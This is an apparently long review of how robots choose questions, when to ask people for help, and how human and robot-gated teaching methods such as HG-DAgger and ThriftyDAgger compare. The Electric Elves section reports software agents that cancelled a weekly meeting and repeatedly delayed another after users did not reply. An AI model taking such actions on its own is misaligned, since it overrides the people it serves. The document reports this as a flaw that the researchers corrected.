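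These results are good evidence against volume removal, but that rule is not hard to beat, since its ideal question is a pair of identical movements. The participants did not rate randomly chosen questions for comparison. They also had to pick one of the two options every time, so the evidence for offering "About Equal" as an answer comes entirely from simulated users who follow the formula.

### Wording

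In a comparison, the owner chooses between whole movements, and the robot has to work out which feature decided her choice. The robot could instead ask her whether distance from the laptop matters. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, call this a feature query. They compared it with demonstration queries and with label queries, a form of binary judgement in which the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right.

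One study first looked at the questions people normally ask one another, on the assumption that these would be easy for people to answer. Twelve people watched videos of four tasks, such as an abstract version of making a sandwich, and questioned an experimenter before trying the tasks themselves. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. Most could be answered yes or no.

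In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. Simon asked two scripted questions of each type. Thirteen people thought the feature queries were the smartest. Ten thought the label queries were the easiest to answer, but the differences in ease could have been due to chance. The table gives the average times in seconds, with totals calculated for this report.

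| Question | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Demonstration | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Feature | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Giving a demonstration takes about seven times as long as answering a label query, but less than twice as long when the time spent watching the robot ask is counted for both. Feature queries took an average of 7 seconds to answer, or about 4 seconds without the cases where a participant did not understand the question and an experimenter had to repeat it. Each type of question was always paired with the same skill, so some of these differences may come from the skills themselves.

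Simon's yes-or-no questions were quick to answer, but the answers could mislead. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal and explained afterwards that it would work only with a full box. Similarly, the owner might tell the robot that it may pass close to her laptop because she is picturing a cup with a lid, when the robot is holding an open one. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest building robots that can also interpret answers such as "sometimes".

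They recommend feature queries as the main type, but warn that these are the hardest for a robot to put in terms that people understand. A question about the gripper's orientation around its x-axis is no use to an owner, but the robot can show her what it means. In the first experiment, people accompanied 59% of their feature queries with a gesture or an action, such as gripping a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A coffee robot could hold the cup at several distances from the laptop and ask whether the distance matters.

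Label queries are still useful because they can cover movements that people would never demonstrate. One of Simon's label queries showed a good way of pouring cereal that was unlike anything the participants had demonstrated, probably because guiding the arm through that movement was awkward. People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues, in their later work on combining demonstrations with comparisons, cite evidence that people want a driverless car to drive more timidly than they do. Similarly, an owner who carries open cups past her laptop every day might still want the robot to take a longer route that avoids the laptop.

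### Order

Uncertainty sampling, a standard rule for choosing questions, picks the one whose answer the robot is least able to predict. A robot that follows it may jump from asking about a laptop to asking about a dishwasher and back. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that this slows teachers down or causes them to make more mistakes. They designed a strategy that uses the flow of the questions to keep the teacher's workload low, and compared it with uncertainty sampling and a hybrid of the two.

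Twenty-six people taught a NAO, a small humanoid robot, that used these strategies. Racca and colleagues concluded that the hybrid strategy was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and the workload people experienced. *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), a dissertation that includes this study, reports that the choice of strategy also affected teachers' error rates and response times.

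Errors caused by a change of topic can cancel much of what the robot gains from a better question. In the earlier example, a question that the two kinds of owner answered 95/5 in opposite directions yielded 0.71 bits. If an abrupt change of topic reduced the owner's accuracy to 85%, the same question would yield only 0.39 bits. A question on the current topic that yields 0.5 bits would then be better. These accuracy figures are invented, and a robot would have to measure how much its owner's accuracy falls when it changes the topic.

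The order of requests by difficulty also matters. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), the robot asked for easy demonstrations first and harder ones later. People taught more quickly and failed fewer demonstrations than with an earlier method called EARLY, and they adapted their teaching to the robot better afterwards. They reported the same workload with both methods. The paper suggests that the workload ratings may reflect the awkward joystick more than the order of the requests.

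When a robot will use both demonstrations and comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues prove in their later paper that collecting the demonstrations first yields the most information. In their set-up, the robot cannot control what a demonstration will show, but it can choose each comparison to provide information that the demonstrations did not.

Questions can also come too late. *EgoAsk* (2026) studies how people teach household robots facts about particular objects, such as which cup belongs to whom. When the questions came after the task, people reported a greater need to reconstruct how they had handled the objects than with EgoAsk's own method. This finding is preliminary because it relies on a single questionnaire item. The three items meant to measure the burden of reconstruction correlated too weakly to form a reliable scale.

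### Questions that show what the robot has learned

The owner also learns from each question. If the robot asks her to compare two routes, she may assume that it is unsure about everything that differs between them. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz treated this as an advantage of robots that ask questions, because the questions can show a teacher where the robot is uncertain.

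The most informative question can mislead a person about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn the most about height, it shows one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. The person concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

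To avoid this, the robot needs to estimate what its question will convey. Habibian and colleagues have it work out the best movement under each reward function it considers plausible, then take the average and the spread of each feature across those movements. For the coffee robot, the result might be an average cup tilt of 0 degrees with no spread, and an average distance from the laptop of 30 centimetres with a spread of 15. The person cannot see these numbers, so the robot uses a model of how she would infer them from its questions. A question that conveys them well keeps the cup level in both movements but varies the distance from the laptop.

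When a robot asks a question, showing the person what it already knows can conflict with learning more. The question that best shows what the robot knows about stacking dishes offers two similar movements that both stack them correctly, at slightly different heights, and the answer tells the robot almost nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore score questions on both how well they show what the robot knows and how much it can learn from the answer, and let the designer set the balance. In a balanced question about the dishes, both movements stack them, but one carries them high in the air first.

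In simulations and studies with people, people learned no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no more about people's preferences from purely revealing questions than from random ones. Robots that balanced the two learned as quickly as the best existing methods and also kept people informed. Balanced questions may also bring more reliable answers, although Habibian and colleagues designed them for another purpose. If the cup stays level on both routes, the owner cannot use that to choose between them, so her answer is more likely to be about the laptop.

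### When the model of the person is wrong

The robot calculates how easy a question is from a model of the person, without observing ease directly. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. If the value of β is wrong, the robot will misjudge which comparisons the person will find hard. The model can fail even with the right β, because it treats a small difference in reward as the only reason a question is hard.

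When the owner answers "About Equal" to the two routes, one of them close to her laptop, she may not care which one the robot takes. Or she may care a great deal but be watching a video filmed from an angle that hides the gap between the cup and the laptop. The robot treats both answers the same way and estimates an 87% probability that she does not mind. In the second case, the answer makes the robot more confident in a wrong conclusion, and it will then carry an open cup past her laptop.

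One way to address this is to learn the model's parameters from the person's answers. Bıyık and colleagues extended their method to estimate each user's threshold, δ, and tested it on simulated users with thresholds from 0 to 2. Learning was slower than with a known threshold, but still faster than without the "About Equal" answer. This accounts for an owner who is more or less discerning than average, but it does not help with the bad camera angle, because the simulated users followed the same formula that the robot was fitting.

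Defenders of the approach can also argue that the model only has to rank questions well enough for the robot to avoid the bad ones. The 27 people in the user studies did find the chosen questions easier, even though their answers may not have followed the Boltzmann model. This argument is reasonable for comparisons like 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, which would be hard to answer under almost any model of human perception.

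More recently, Merker and colleagues (2026) made the model more detailed by giving each feature its own β. This covers one kind of ambiguous comparison, in which the person chooses by one feature and ignores another. But the robot still has to find out which features the person considered, and asking takes more of their time.

Ratings of ease cannot show how well any of these models works, because an owner who compares two routes by the wrong feature may find the choice very easy. Researchers can count errors when a task has correct answers, but only the owner knows how she feels about coffee near her laptop. For preferences like this, researchers could show her the same comparison on different days and count how often her answer changes. This would detect guessing, but not an owner who misreads the video the same way each time.

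## Planning around people who may not respond

Even a well-chosen question helps only if someone answers it. In the laptop example, asking is worth ρ(10η − 6) before subtracting the cost of the interruption. If the owner replies 30% of the time (ρ = 0.3) and is right 90% of the time (η = 0.9), the question is worth 0.9. Improving the question so that she is always right would raise that to 1.2. Asking the original question at a time of day when she replies 60% of the time would raise it to 1.8. Researchers who put robots among busy people therefore plan whom to ask and when, and what the robot should do if nobody replies.

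### How long to wait

Some of this planning began with software assistants. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might not see a message asking about it.

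The first version of Friday learned from its users when to decide alone and when to ask, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another followed a rule it had learned and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

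A fixed limit ignores both the harm a wrong decision could do and the cost of the delay. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides and for how long. The strategy H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes to answer and then lets the agent decide. The expected value of waiting until time T is

value = sum over reply times t before T of P(reply at t) × (quality of the person's decision − cost of waiting until t) + P(no reply by T) × (quality of the agent's decision − cost of waiting until T)

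For the coffee robot, following the owner's answer is worth 5 and going at once is worth 2, so a reply gains 3. Suppose replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute. Waiting then gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 per minute. If the coffee cools slowly at first and then faster, so that the loss after t minutes is 0.1 × t², the loss per minute reaches 0.6 after three minutes. The robot should stop waiting then, by which time there is a 45% chance that she has replied. If the coffee instead lost a steady 0.4 per minute, the robot would never have a reason to give up, because each further minute would be worth as much as the last. (These rates are invented.)

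The agent can also delay the decision. Friday could tell everyone that the meeting would start 15 minutes late, which inconvenienced them but gave the user longer to answer. A coffee robot could put the cup on a warming plate while it waits. Because the planner compares whole sequences of actions in advance, it can find that one long delay is better than fifty short ones.

The new version ran day and night and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions sensible, although they were among the system's users. Some users wanted more control, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. An owner could use such a rule to stop a robot from bringing open cups near her laptop without her permission.

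### Choosing a route by who is likely to answer

A mobile robot can also choose which people it will meet. Rosenthal and colleagues built a planning model for office robots called a HOP-POMDP, where HOP stands for "human observation provider". Like Boutilier's model of preference questions, it is a POMDP, but the hidden fact is the robot's position in the building. An office worker can tell the robot where it is, and the robot then works out which way to go.

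An ordinary POMDP for navigation contains the possible positions, the robot's actions and sensor readings, the probabilities that link them, and the rewards. The HOP-POMDP adds an action for asking. It also gives each person a known location, a response probability ρ, an accuracy η and an asking cost c. The robot can ask only the person at its current position, and asking does not move it.

| Result of asking | Probability | Reward |
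|---|---|---|
| The person names the right position | ρη | −c |
| The person names a wrong position | ρ(1 − η) | −c |
| Nobody replies | 1 − ρ | 0 |

Rosenthal and colleagues assume that an unanswered question bothers nobody, so their model gives it no penalty. The robot can therefore try asking people who are seldom in. If it gets no reply, it takes the best action that does not involve asking, because in the model asking again would also get no reply.

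Solving the model gives a plan that weighs the length of a route against the chance of finding help along it. Rosenthal and colleagues collected data on who was available in 78 offices and planned a robot's trip to a laboratory past 37 of them. With a reward of 100 for arriving and a penalty of 1 per answered question, the robot took a longer route past people who were more often available. They conclude that it would complete more trips this way, but give no count of completed trips.

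A newly installed robot will not have values for each person's ρ and η, so Rosenthal and colleagues designed an algorithm, LM-HOP, that estimates them while the robot works. The robot mostly follows a single plan based on its current estimates but takes some random actions to learn more. As printed, the rule makes random actions more common over time, which is the reverse of usual practice and may be a misprint. After each question, the robot updates a running average of every person's response rate, weighted by the probability that the robot is at that person's office. If a reply names an office, the robot raises its estimate of that occupant's accuracy and lowers its estimates for the others, using the same weights. Computing a new plan is slow, so the robot does so only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that someone's replies no longer fit the estimates behind the current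 plan.

In a small simulated test, the robot could meet two people who always answered correctly, but one replied only 70% of the time and the other only 40%. LM-HOP started with estimates of zero and reached 67% and 41% after 1,000 to 2,000 runs. It computed 20 to 30 plans in the process, while earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million on a problem of similar size. But at ten runs a day, a robot would need 100 to 200 days to learn the rates, and its owner's habits might change in that time.

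The estimates can also go wrong in a way that more data may not fix. When nobody replies, the robot still does not know where it is, so it does not know who failed to answer. Suppose it is 75% sure it is outside the office of someone who always replies, but is really outside one whose occupant is never there. It will count three-quarters of the silence against the person who always replies. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimates may never reach the true values. A household robot that calls out a question without knowing who is in earshot would have the same problem.

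LM-HOP also gave up some reward to learn. It earned an average of 3.02 per run, compared with −0.22 for a robot that only explored and 4.74 for one that always followed its current plan. A robot that knew the true rates from the start earned 5.58. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP, because the robot that never explored earned very little whenever it started with the path to the less available person. That is a reasonable argument for preferring more consistent results, but their averages do not support the paper's claim that LM-HOP earns more than both alternatives.

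### Waiting at the lift

In the HOP-POMDP, the cost of asking a person stays the same however many questions she has already answered. A robot using this model could pass the same helpful person every day and ask her every time. Researchers found reasons to change this in field work with CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University.

CoBot has no arms, so it needs people to open doors and press lift buttons. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) also had it escort visitors to meetings and ask them where it was when it became unsure. Under one rule they considered, it asks only if its possible locations call for different next moves, which spares the visitor needless questions.

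In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people when they would leave their offices to help CoBot use the lift or make coffee. Their willingness depended significantly on how recently and how often the robot had already asked, and on whether they were in a meeting. Most would walk up to 15 metres. They were less willing to help again after an unnecessary trip. If they found somebody already at the lift who could have helped, 47% would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody was there.

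CoBot therefore goes to the lift first, where anyone who turns up will be pressing the button anyway. The researchers had to decide how long it should wait there before going to the offices. When they assumed that people arrived at random but at a steady average rate, the robot never left, much like the coffee robot whose coffee cools steadily. They turned instead to the ski-rental problem. A skier who does not know how long she will keep skiing can rent until she has spent the price of a pair of skis, and then buy. Similarly, CoBot waits about as long as it would take to fetch someone, then goes to the offices. This guarantees that it takes at most twice the expected time of going straight to the offices, and requires no estimate of how often people use the lift.

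In simulation, a robot that only waited at the lift took an average of 5 minutes to find help on one floor and 10 on another. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under 3 minutes. A robot that combined the two strategies was faster than the first and slower than the second, but it visited half as many offices as the second on the floor where waiting took 5 minutes, and 20% fewer on the other.

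Early response rates can be misleading, as the real robot's first trials showed. CoBot only waited at the lift in these trials, and it completed 66 trips between floors with an average wait of one minute. The researchers had expected much longer waits, but curious people were following the robot around. The novelty had worn off by the time the researchers tried the combined method, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving for the offices. A household robot that learns its owner's ρ in its first week could be misled in the same way.

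### Telling an unhelpful person from a busy one

An owner who ignores the robot during a phone call may still be happy to help at breakfast. A single number for availability cannot represent this difference. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) criticised Rosenthal's model for this limitation and built one that separates a person's general helpfulness from her circumstances.

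In one study, 140 people played an IT administrator in a virtual office. They hurried between rooms to maintain computers and lost points if they were late. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Out of 1,260 requests, players led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time and ignored the request 45.3% of the time. The rest were mistakes, such as agreeing to help and then immediately stopping.

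The model that fitted these data was

P(helps) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(h + k₁ + k₂ × busyness + k₃ × busyness × frequency)))

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which the robot cannot observe, and the three k values are constants fitted to the data. Busyness is the shortest time the person would need to reach her next task, divided by the time she has. Frequency is how often the robot asked her in their last five encounters. Busy people helped much less. Frequent requests made no significant difference to people with free time, but made busy people even less likely to help.

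The robot starts with a belief about each person's h and updates it after every request. In a made-up example, a helpful owner agrees 90% of the time when she is free and 50% of the time during a call, while an unhelpful owner agrees 30% and 5% of the time. If the robot starts out thinking both types equally likely, a refusal during a call lowers the probability it assigns to her being helpful from 50% to 34%, and a refusal when she is free lowers it to 13%. A robot that ignored the call would treat the two refusals alike and might stop asking someone who was only busy.

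Because the planner accounts for its uncertainty about h, it may ask a stranger for help partly to find out how helpful she is. In another user study, the robot performed 1.5 times as well as robots whose models left out either the person or the circumstances. It also asked less often, by a factor of 1.2, but received more help on average.

This is good evidence for modelling both, at least among people under time pressure. But the participants were paid online workers, and the robot was a figure on their screens. The model also treats inaccurate help as no help, so it merges ρ and η. That was reasonable when only about 4% of responses were mistakes, but it would be less reasonable for questions about preferences, where the robot cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

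### Weighing a person's effort against a refusal

A person can refuse one request and agree to the next, especially if the robot explains why it needs help. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a robot system called MICoBot that negotiates with a person over who will do each step of a household task. It compares two costs for each step:

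cost if the robot does it = expected time steps, including time lost to failures

cost if the person does it = α × her expected time steps ÷ p

The factor α indicates how much more a unit of her effort counts than a unit of the robot's, and p is the estimated chance that she will agree. Unlike ρ, p counts a refusal the same as silence.

Suppose that clearing the table around the laptop would take the robot 60 steps and the owner 10, and that her effort counts triple (α = 3). Giving her the job costs 30 ÷ p, where p is the chance that she agrees, which is less than 60 only if p is above 50%. Yu and colleagues set α to 10 in their trials with people. At that value, giving her the job would cost 100 even if she were certain to agree, so the robot would do it alone.

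Dividing by p can greatly overstate the cost of asking a reluctant person. At p = 0.25, the formula gives a cost of 120, as if the owner had cleared the table four times. But if she refuses three times and then agrees, she clears it only once. If hearing each request cost her the equivalent of 2 steps, her total would be 30 + 4 × 2 = 38, still less than 60. A robot that uses the formula will therefore sometimes do a job slowly when a few requests would have cost less, unless refusing is a considerable burden.

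MICoBot estimates p by having a language model judge the person's attitude from the conversation so far. In one logged trial, a participant turned down two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 0.05. After the robot explained that it could not use scissors, she accepted the next two requests and the estimate rose to 0.8. For the table-clearing job, the same change would reduce the cost of asking from 600 to 37.5. Friendly remarks such as "thank you" also raised the estimate, which may be risky with an owner who is polite even when she doesn't intend to help.

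Eighteen people each did one of three tasks with a real robot: opening and pouring out a package, assembling a toy car or packing a gift box. Each person did the task once with MICoBot and once with a language model that planned the work without data on which steps the robot could manage. MICoBot completed the task 78% of the time, compared with 28% for the language model, and 78% of participants preferred MICoBot. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the language model. They accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation.

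Estimating p may not explain much of this success. The language model failed mainly because it gave the robot jobs that the robot could not do. In simulation, MICoBot succeeded in 63.75% of trials with the estimate and 62.5% without it, a difference of one trial in 80. The simulated person did 25% of the steps with the estimate and 28% without it. The estimate may have made little difference because a robot that cannot use scissors has to ask for help with them, however unlikely the person is to agree. It should matter more when the robot can do a job by itself, but badly or slowly.

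### Predicting whether help will be useful

An owner who always comes when the robot calls may still be unable to get it unstuck. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore predict whether help will be useful rather than whether anyone will give it. They studied robots that explore tunnels and similar places while a remote operator watches. The operator can choose a point on the map for the robot to go to, but a poor choice may not help.

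The system learned only from records of 134 simulated missions, cut into more than 99,000 overlapping or separate stretches of 100 time steps. It did not try out new actions during training. It learned when to send an alert and how to predict the robot's progress, both by itself and after help.

The system earns +1 for each step on which the robot explores new ground and −1 for each step on which it does not. An alert that brings help earns between 6 and 11 if the robot then makes progress, depending on how much new ground it covers, and −1 if it does not. When nobody responds to an alert, the system earns −1 if the robot makes progress anyway and +1 if it stays stuck, since help was then needed. An unanswered alert can earn a reward, whereas in the HOP-POMDP it earns nothing. Rewarding such alerts makes sense for teaching a robot to recognise when it is stuck, but the reward contains no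 penalty for alerting an operator who is busy elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues compared the system with three others in simulation. One sent an alert whenever the robot stopped moving or exploring for a set time, another applied fixed cut-offs to the two predictions, and the third, LinUCB, learned from the current situation without planning ahead. With simulated expert operators, the new system explored 232 square metres, compared with 224 for LinUCB and 199 for the fixed-time rule. With novices, the figures were 217, 206 and 190. Its advantage over LinUCB was larger per alert, at about 26% more area explored with both groups. To check that the help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

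Simulated operators always responded at once, so these results measure only how well the system predicts useful help. In a study, 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot for ten minutes under each of three conditions while also checking objects it had detected.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed-time alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
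| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.54 | 43.78 | 39.45 |

The learned alerts produced significantly more exploration and less workload than either of the other conditions. But people did not trust the robot more or rate the alerts as more useful than the fixed-time ones. The study did not include LinUCB. Workload was highest when the robot never asked for help. Participants said that alerts saved them from having to watch the robot constantly, especially while they were checking objects. A well-timed request can therefore reduce effort for an operator who is responsible for a robot, but it is less clear that this applies to an owner who was not already watching the robot.

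### Who is nearby, and how the robot asks

When several people could help, it matters who用 last dealt with the robot. In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), 38 people worked in pairs to build Lego models with a robot that carried bricks between them. A researcher secretly controlled the robot, made it get lost or stuck, and then had it ask for a push. The person who had given it the last command was most likely to help, followed by whoever was closer. A coffee robot should probably ask whoever ordered the coffee before it asks the person sitting next to the laptop.

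The way a robot asks can also change ρ. Nanavati and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were more likely to help robots that asked politely, gave a reason or said the matter was urgent. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) tested three styles on 24 people who met a delivery robot in virtual reality. The robot asked aloud, showed emotion, or projected a simple game onto the pavement. When it was stuck, for example, it projected Pac-Man ghosts ahead of itself, which a passer-by could chase by pushing the robot. The game made people more willing to help, especially when helping took more physical effort. Participants found the spoken request less polite.

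A higher response rate achieved this way does not mean that the interruption is less disruptive. Emotional displays made participants empathize with the robot but trust its abilities less, and an owner may resent a sad face that appears every time the robot asks for something. Games may also lose their appeal with repetition, just as CoBot's novelty wore off. Giving a reason seems safer at home because it also helps the owner judge whether the request is worth getting up for.

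## Letting people teach when they choose, and learning without questions

All the methods described so far let the robot decide when to interrupt. But an owner who sees the robot moving an open cup toward her laptop can tell at once that something is wrong and how much it matters. She can catch the robot's arm without waiting for a question if the laptop is new, or let the cup pass if she is about to throw the laptop away. Supporters of human-gated teaching would let her choose when to intervene, partly for this reason and partly because people dislike constant questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), the humanoid robot Simon asked a question after every example, and some of its teachers complained that it bombarded them.

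### Taking control and giving it back

Much of the work on human-gated teaching concerns imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person's actions without first learning a reward function. The simplest method trains the robot on recordings of a person doing the task. Small errors then lead the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes bigger errors. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by collecting the person's actions while the robot is partly in control. At each step, the robot carries out either the person's action or its own, chosen by a weighted coin toss, and records the person's action either way.

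Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can spoil the actions the robot is supposed to copy. A driver whose steering only sometimes turns the car feels a lag and changes how she drives. She may overcorrect, as pilots often do when an automatic system alters their inputs.

In human-gated DAgger, the robot drives until the person sees it getting into trouble. She then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control when she is ready. The robot adds only these recoveries to its training data.

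Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the robot was in control more of the time. The researchers hypothesize that the lag was affecting the driver's steering by then.

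A robot can also learn from when a person chooses to step in. HG-DAgger trains several versions of the robot's controller and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It logs this uncertainty whenever the driver takes over, then averages the last quarter of the log to estimate the level at which a person would probably step in. A coffee robot could use its owner's interventions in the same way to learn when to stop and ask her.

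A push on the robot's arm is also human-gated, because the person chooses when to give it. The robots that Losey and colleagues studied use a push to revise their reward function instead of copying the movement. A push also shows where on the route the problem lies, which the person might find hard to explain before the robot has moved the coffee off the counter. But she has to be within reach of the arm.

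### The cost of watching

A person can step in at the right moment only if she is watching. Suppose, for illustration, that each coffee delivery takes two minutes and the owner needs to correct one in fifty. She would spend 100 minutes watching for every correction. If the robot instead asked her a ten-second question before each delivery, the fifty questions would take about eight minutes. Watching takes less extra time if she is already sitting at the table waiting for her coffee, because she will probably see the cup coming anyway.

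She must also notice danger and respond to it quickly, and Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which the expert can't do this. Jiang and colleagues point out that even expert operators do not always choose the best moment to help a robot, and that novices may not understand what it can do alone. Giving back control is also difficult because the person has to guess how the robot will behave once she lets go, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *LazyDAgger*.

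### Fewer and longer interruptions

In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to call the person, so she doesn't have to watch it. An early one, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict when the robot's action would differ too much from hers. The robot hands her control when the classifier predicts a large difference and takes it back when the classifier no longer does. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control can switch repeatedly between them.

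Hoque and colleagues measure the burden of this as

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions by the person

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. If she takes over ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. At L = 5, the burdens are 120 and 40, although she performs 20 actions in both cases.

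LazyDAgger therefore makes it harder for the robot to regain control than to give it up. Once the person is in control, the robot no longer needs a prediction, because it can compare her actions with what it would have done. It takes over again only when the two agree closely. The method also adds random noise to her actions so that she demonstrates recoveries from a wider range of positions.

LazyDAgger made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, both on three simulated movement tasks and in a test with a real robot handling fabric, where it also succeeded more often. However, the supervisor in the three movement tasks was a trained program, which has no other work to interrupt. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger needed more actions from the supervisor than SafeDAgger did, so which method is less of a burden depends on how long each switch takes. If a method makes six fewer switches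 but needs 30 more actions, the person saves time only if each switch takes longer than five actions.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

A difference between the robot's action and the person's is a poor guide to danger. A robot can move an empty gripper through the air in many acceptable ways, but it has little room for error when it sets a cup down beside a laptop. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces this signal with novelty and risk.

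To measure novelty, the robot trains several controllers on different samples of the person's demonstrations. If the controllers disagree about what to do, the situation is probably unlike anything the person has shown it. To measure risk, the robot estimates its chance of completing the task from where it is, giving less credit for success that is further away, and subtracts the result from 1. A coffee robot may have passed the laptop a hundred times, so passing it again is not novel, but it may still be risky because the gap is narrow. The robot calls for help if either measure exceeds its threshold.

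The person sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the level that only that share of the robot's earlier situations exceeded. Because either novelty or risk can trigger a call, the total can exceed the budget. In a simulated task where the robot had to thread a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both as roughly within the 1% budget, but together they come to nearly twice that.

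After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot completed this task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. When the researchers removed either the novelty test or the risk test, the figure fell to 49. They conclude that the robot chose moments at least as informative as those an expert would choose. But the person performed an average of 43.6 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger, so the ThriftyDAgger robot may have done better because it had more human actions to learn from.

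These averages also show that the comparison between the methods depends on whether watching counts as work. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 0.88 times per run, while with HG-DAgger she intervened 1.49 times. If only switches and actions count, ThriftyDAgger is less work for her when taking over and handing back together take longer than performing about 38 actions. But with HG-DAgger she also had to watch the robot perform 97 actions. If watching an action takes as much of her time as performing one, ThriftyDAgger is less work however fast the switches are.

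Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to look after three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, but HG-DAgger required them to watch all three robots, which left no time for the game.

| Method | Interventions | Actions by the person | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
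| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. This is good evidence against relying on human-gated teaching for several robots at once, but weaker evidence about a home with one robot. When a single surgical robot learned to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, and the person did about the same amount of work with each.

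### Asking when more than one plan remains

A robot that follows spoken instructions may be unsure what to do when an instruction is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that lets the robot ask. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model assigns a confidence to each option. KnowNo discards the unlikely ones, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

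The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a designer wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time and has 19 example situations with known right answers. She records the model's confidence in each right answer and sets the cut-off at the second-lowest score. If a new situation comes from the same source, the model's confidence in its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19 scores. It falls below the cut-off if it takes one of the lowest two places, which happens 10% of the time.

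Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and the owner tells the robot to put her coffee on the desk. If the model gives 0.55 to the left of the laptop, 0.30 to the right, 0.10 to the shelf above and 0.05 to anything else, two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which side she wants. If the model gives 0.85 to the left, the robot puts the coffee there without asking. For plans with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step in each sequence. Ren and colleagues used 400 example situations and report that the robot needed 10 to 24% less help with KnowNo than with the other methods they tested.

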